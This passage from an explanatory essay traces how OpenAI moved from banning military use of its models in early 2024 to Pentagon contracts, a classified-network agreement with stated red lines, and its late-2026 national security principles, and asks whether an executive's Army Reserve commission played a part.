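On its most natural reading, the old policy barred armed forces from using ChatGPT at all, even to write code or process purchase orders. The new policy banned harmful uses, whoever the customer was. It allowed paperwork and still forbade designing a missile, but it left the status of many uses in between unclear, such as analysing intelligence or planning an operation. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesman, would not tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

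Felix first explained the rewrite as an attempt to set out universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the January 2024 revision as making the rules "clearer" and does not mention the military. This explanation is weak because the new text was less clear than the old one on the question that mattered most to the Pentagon.

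OpenAI's other explanation was more convincing. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. According to Army Technology, a spokesperson said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. That doubt is plausible, because the ban appeared in a list of physically dangerous activities and fixing software isn't one. But an exception for cyber defence would have removed the doubt. OpenAI instead deleted the whole phrase, and Felix said it wanted "the ability to have these discussions" about national security.

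The critics The Intercept consulted thought OpenAI was weakening its position on military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, argued that the new policy put compliance with the law ahead of safety, and that much of warfare is lawful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the wording vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that the narrower focus on weapons would let OpenAI support military operations while claiming to have no part in weapons. She called that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. OpenAI's later agreements have largely matched her prediction.

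OpenAI employees later revealed that the Pentagon was already using the company's models in 2023, while the ban was still in place, through Microsoft, which sold them under its own terms, TechRadar reported. Dropping the ban allowed OpenAI to deal with the Pentagon directly.

### From drone defence to a $200 million contract

OpenAI began to recruit people with national security connections. It appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), to its board and hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. It also hired Palantir's former chief information security officer. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was quietly pitching its products to the military.

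On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence company that makes drones and the software to control them. The two planned to combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and Lattice software to protect American and allied forces from drones and other aircraft, according to the press release reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported that OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and help "detect, assess and respond" to attacks in real time.

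The partnership tested the new policy because a system that brings down incoming drones is hard to describe as anything other than part of a weapon. Such a system protects people and usually kills nobody, so it is about the easiest military use to justify. OpenAI was working on one, though only for defence, less than a year after deleting the words "military and warfare".

In April 2025 Altman told an audience at Vanderbilt University that OpenAI was proud to "engage in national security areas" and really wanted to do so, OODA Loop reported. On 2 June, eleven days before Weil's swearing-in, Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's federal partnerships, said she was working on four projects involving the national laboratories, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the defence industry, according to The Washington Times (2025).

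The Pentagon announced its contract with OpenAI on 16 June 2025, three days after the ceremony. OpenAI would build prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise [administrative] domains", according to the official notice that HigherGov reproduces. The contract was worth $200 million, but the Pentagon initially committed only $1,999,998, about 1 per cent. It expected the work to finish in July 2026. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this timetable with those of other large Pentagon technology contracts, some of which spread their headline value over a decade.

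OpenAI (2025) described the same contract differently, saying its models would help transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. It did not use the word "warfighting", and it added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. Neither description is false, but someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would have thought the Pentagon was buying administrative software.

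The contract documents support the Pentagon's description. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages of them. They cover the contract with OpenAI and similar ones with Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported that the prototypes were to improve "military advantage" as well as decision-making, in areas from logistics to intelligence and combat.

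All four companies also agreed to give the Pentagon feedback on its strategy for adopting AI. In return, they could receive briefings on military operations and on the Pentagon's "plans and strategies for future AI adoption". OpenAI's contract therefore offered much of the access that critics feared the company would gain through Weil, which makes his commission less valuable to it than it first appears. It also means that OpenAI was advising the Pentagon on AI as a supplier while one of its executives advised the Army as an officer.

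### The classified agreement

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. The platform serves 3 million civilian and military staff, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). The Pentagon also wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models on its classified networks. Anthropic insisted on contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its negotiations collapsed. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label that a federal judge overturned in August. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the collapse of Anthropic's negotiations.

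The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which set out three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use the company's models to monitor the American public on a mass scale, to control autonomous weapons or to automate decisions with serious consequences. As safeguards, OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud and not on devices in the field, that it would keep control of its safety systems, and that its engineers and researchers with security clearances would monitor the work.

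The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. It permits use "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where neither the law nor Pentagon policy requires human control, this clause does not prohibit such use. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes cannot weaken it. In the published extract, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is cited with a version date, and that sentence is about testing.

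OpenAI relied heavily on cloud deployment as a safeguard, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon has to run its model on board. A source quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) replied that much of the work before a strike, such as identifying and tracking targets, already happens in the cloud. OpenAI is probably right that its models could not steer a missile under this agreement, but the agreement does much less to stop them from helping to choose the target.

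The contract's other weak point was surveillance. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that American agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it may amount to mass surveillance.

OpenAI revised the agreement on 2 March, after Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally monitor Americans with the system, including through purchased data. It also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. These changes largely answered Jain's objection, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental. OpenAI's published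 revision did not change the weapons clause.

Nobody outside the government and the company can check the rest. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokeswoman sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The lawsuit later produced an amendment dated 27 February, which allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the released Google and xAI documents lack. OpenAI may therefore have won stronger terms than its competitors, but the government blacked out the whole section, so this cannot be confirmed from the documents.

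Another disputed document from the lawsuit describes special OpenAI models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely decline a request. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew this hours later. OpenAI says it was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase. The Pentagon says only that it was not the final version and that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. In September the lawyer promised to supply the correct version but gave no date.

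Even if OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon did ask for models that refuse less. That is hard to reconcile with Mulligan's LinkedIn post in March defending the deal. She wrote that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave", according to Glover.

### The rules at the end of 2026

OpenAI published general principles for such work on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes them as consistent with the three red lines. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment". But they do not require a person to approve every action by a system if people set limits beforehand on the type of target, the area and the duration. Helping to select targets is "not categorically disallowed", though it requires closer review. The principles also do not categorically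 exclude offensive military operations.

These principles show how far the company had moved. In January 2024, after OpenAI had dropped the ban, Felix still said that nobody, including the military, could use its models to injure people or destroy property. Offensive operations normally do both. The larger change in OpenAI's position therefore came gradually, after the much-noticed deletion of the ban.

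The usage policy in force since 20 November 2026 looks strict by comparison. It forbids the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons and any national security work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved. The weapons ban also appears in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the version in force when the company signed the classified agreement, and ConductAtlas notes that this version already required approval for national security uses. The latest policy adds that OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions case by case. The rules for ordinary customers are now arguably tighter than they were in early 2024, but the Pentagon's use is governed by its contract.

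OpenAI's Pentagon business has continued to grow. At the end of August 2026, the Pentagon introduced ChatGPT Mil, its own version of ChatGPT for unclassified work (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans repeated the three red lines to The Intercept. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads the company's strategic initiatives in national security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

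### Does Weil's commission reflect the shift?

Weil took his oath on a Friday and the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract the following Monday, which makes a connection look likely. He was also in charge of the products that OpenAI was starting to sell to the government.

The dates are probably close by coincidence. McKay's *OpenAI Awarded $200M US Defense Contract, Announces OpenAI for Government* reports that OpenAI beat 11 other bidders for the contract, and such a competition takes longer than a weekend. Parmeter and Sankar had been working on the detachment since early 2024. The contract also came from the Pentagon's central AI office, while the Army ran the detachment.

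Weil's commission cannot have caused OpenAI to lift the ban, because the company lifted it 17 months earlier, before he worked there. The Anduril partnership also predates his commission. He could in theory have influenced the classified agreement, since he was still at OpenAI when it was signed, but no public evidence shows that he did. Levy's worry about dual loyalty applies to that kind of decision.

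Weil's commission is unlikely to have had a large influence on OpenAI's military work. Google and xAI won similar contracts in 2025 and agreed to classified work in 2026, though none of the detachment's seven known officers came from either company. Meta had an officer in the detachment but was not among the four companies with these contracts. OpenAI published its July 2026 principles, its most permissive to that point, almost three months after Weil left.

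Lifting the ban may have helped make the commission possible, because Weil would have been in an awkward position advising the Army on AI while his own company forbade the Army to use its products. But the usage policy governs customers, not what employees do in their spare time, and the invitation came from a Palantir executive acting on a plan he had drawn up with a Pentagon official. The policy change did not lead OpenAI to send Weil, and he told WIRED that his service was a personal matter.

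OpenAI's announcements fit his account. When the company launched its government business three days after the ceremony, it mentioned neither Weil nor the detachment, although a product chief in uniform would have been an obvious selling point. Its statements on the classified agreement and the July principles do not mention him either. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI also had good reason not to advertise a connection that critics were calling a conflict of interest.

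The commission is better evidence of a change in Silicon Valley as a whole than of a change in OpenAI's policy. Weil told WIRED that ten years earlier it "probably would have gotten me canceled", but that people now saw such service as important. He cannot have meant OpenAI's policy, because OpenAI did not exist in June 2015.

Levy agreed with him and recalled an incident from Weil's time at Facebook. Palmer Luckey, whose virtual-reality company Facebook had bought, drove a former military Humvee with toy machine guns onto the campus, and someone called the police. Facebook later pushed Luckey out, and he co-founded Anduril. In May 2025, a month before Bosworth joined the Army Reserve, Meta announced it would pursue military contracts with Anduril. Google, which had no officer in the detachment, also dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance that year, as The Intercept noted.

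OpenAI's executives had come to accept military work more than some of their staff and customers had. Glover reported that the rate at which people uninstalled ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent in the days after OpenAI announced the classified agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on 7 March 2026. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".
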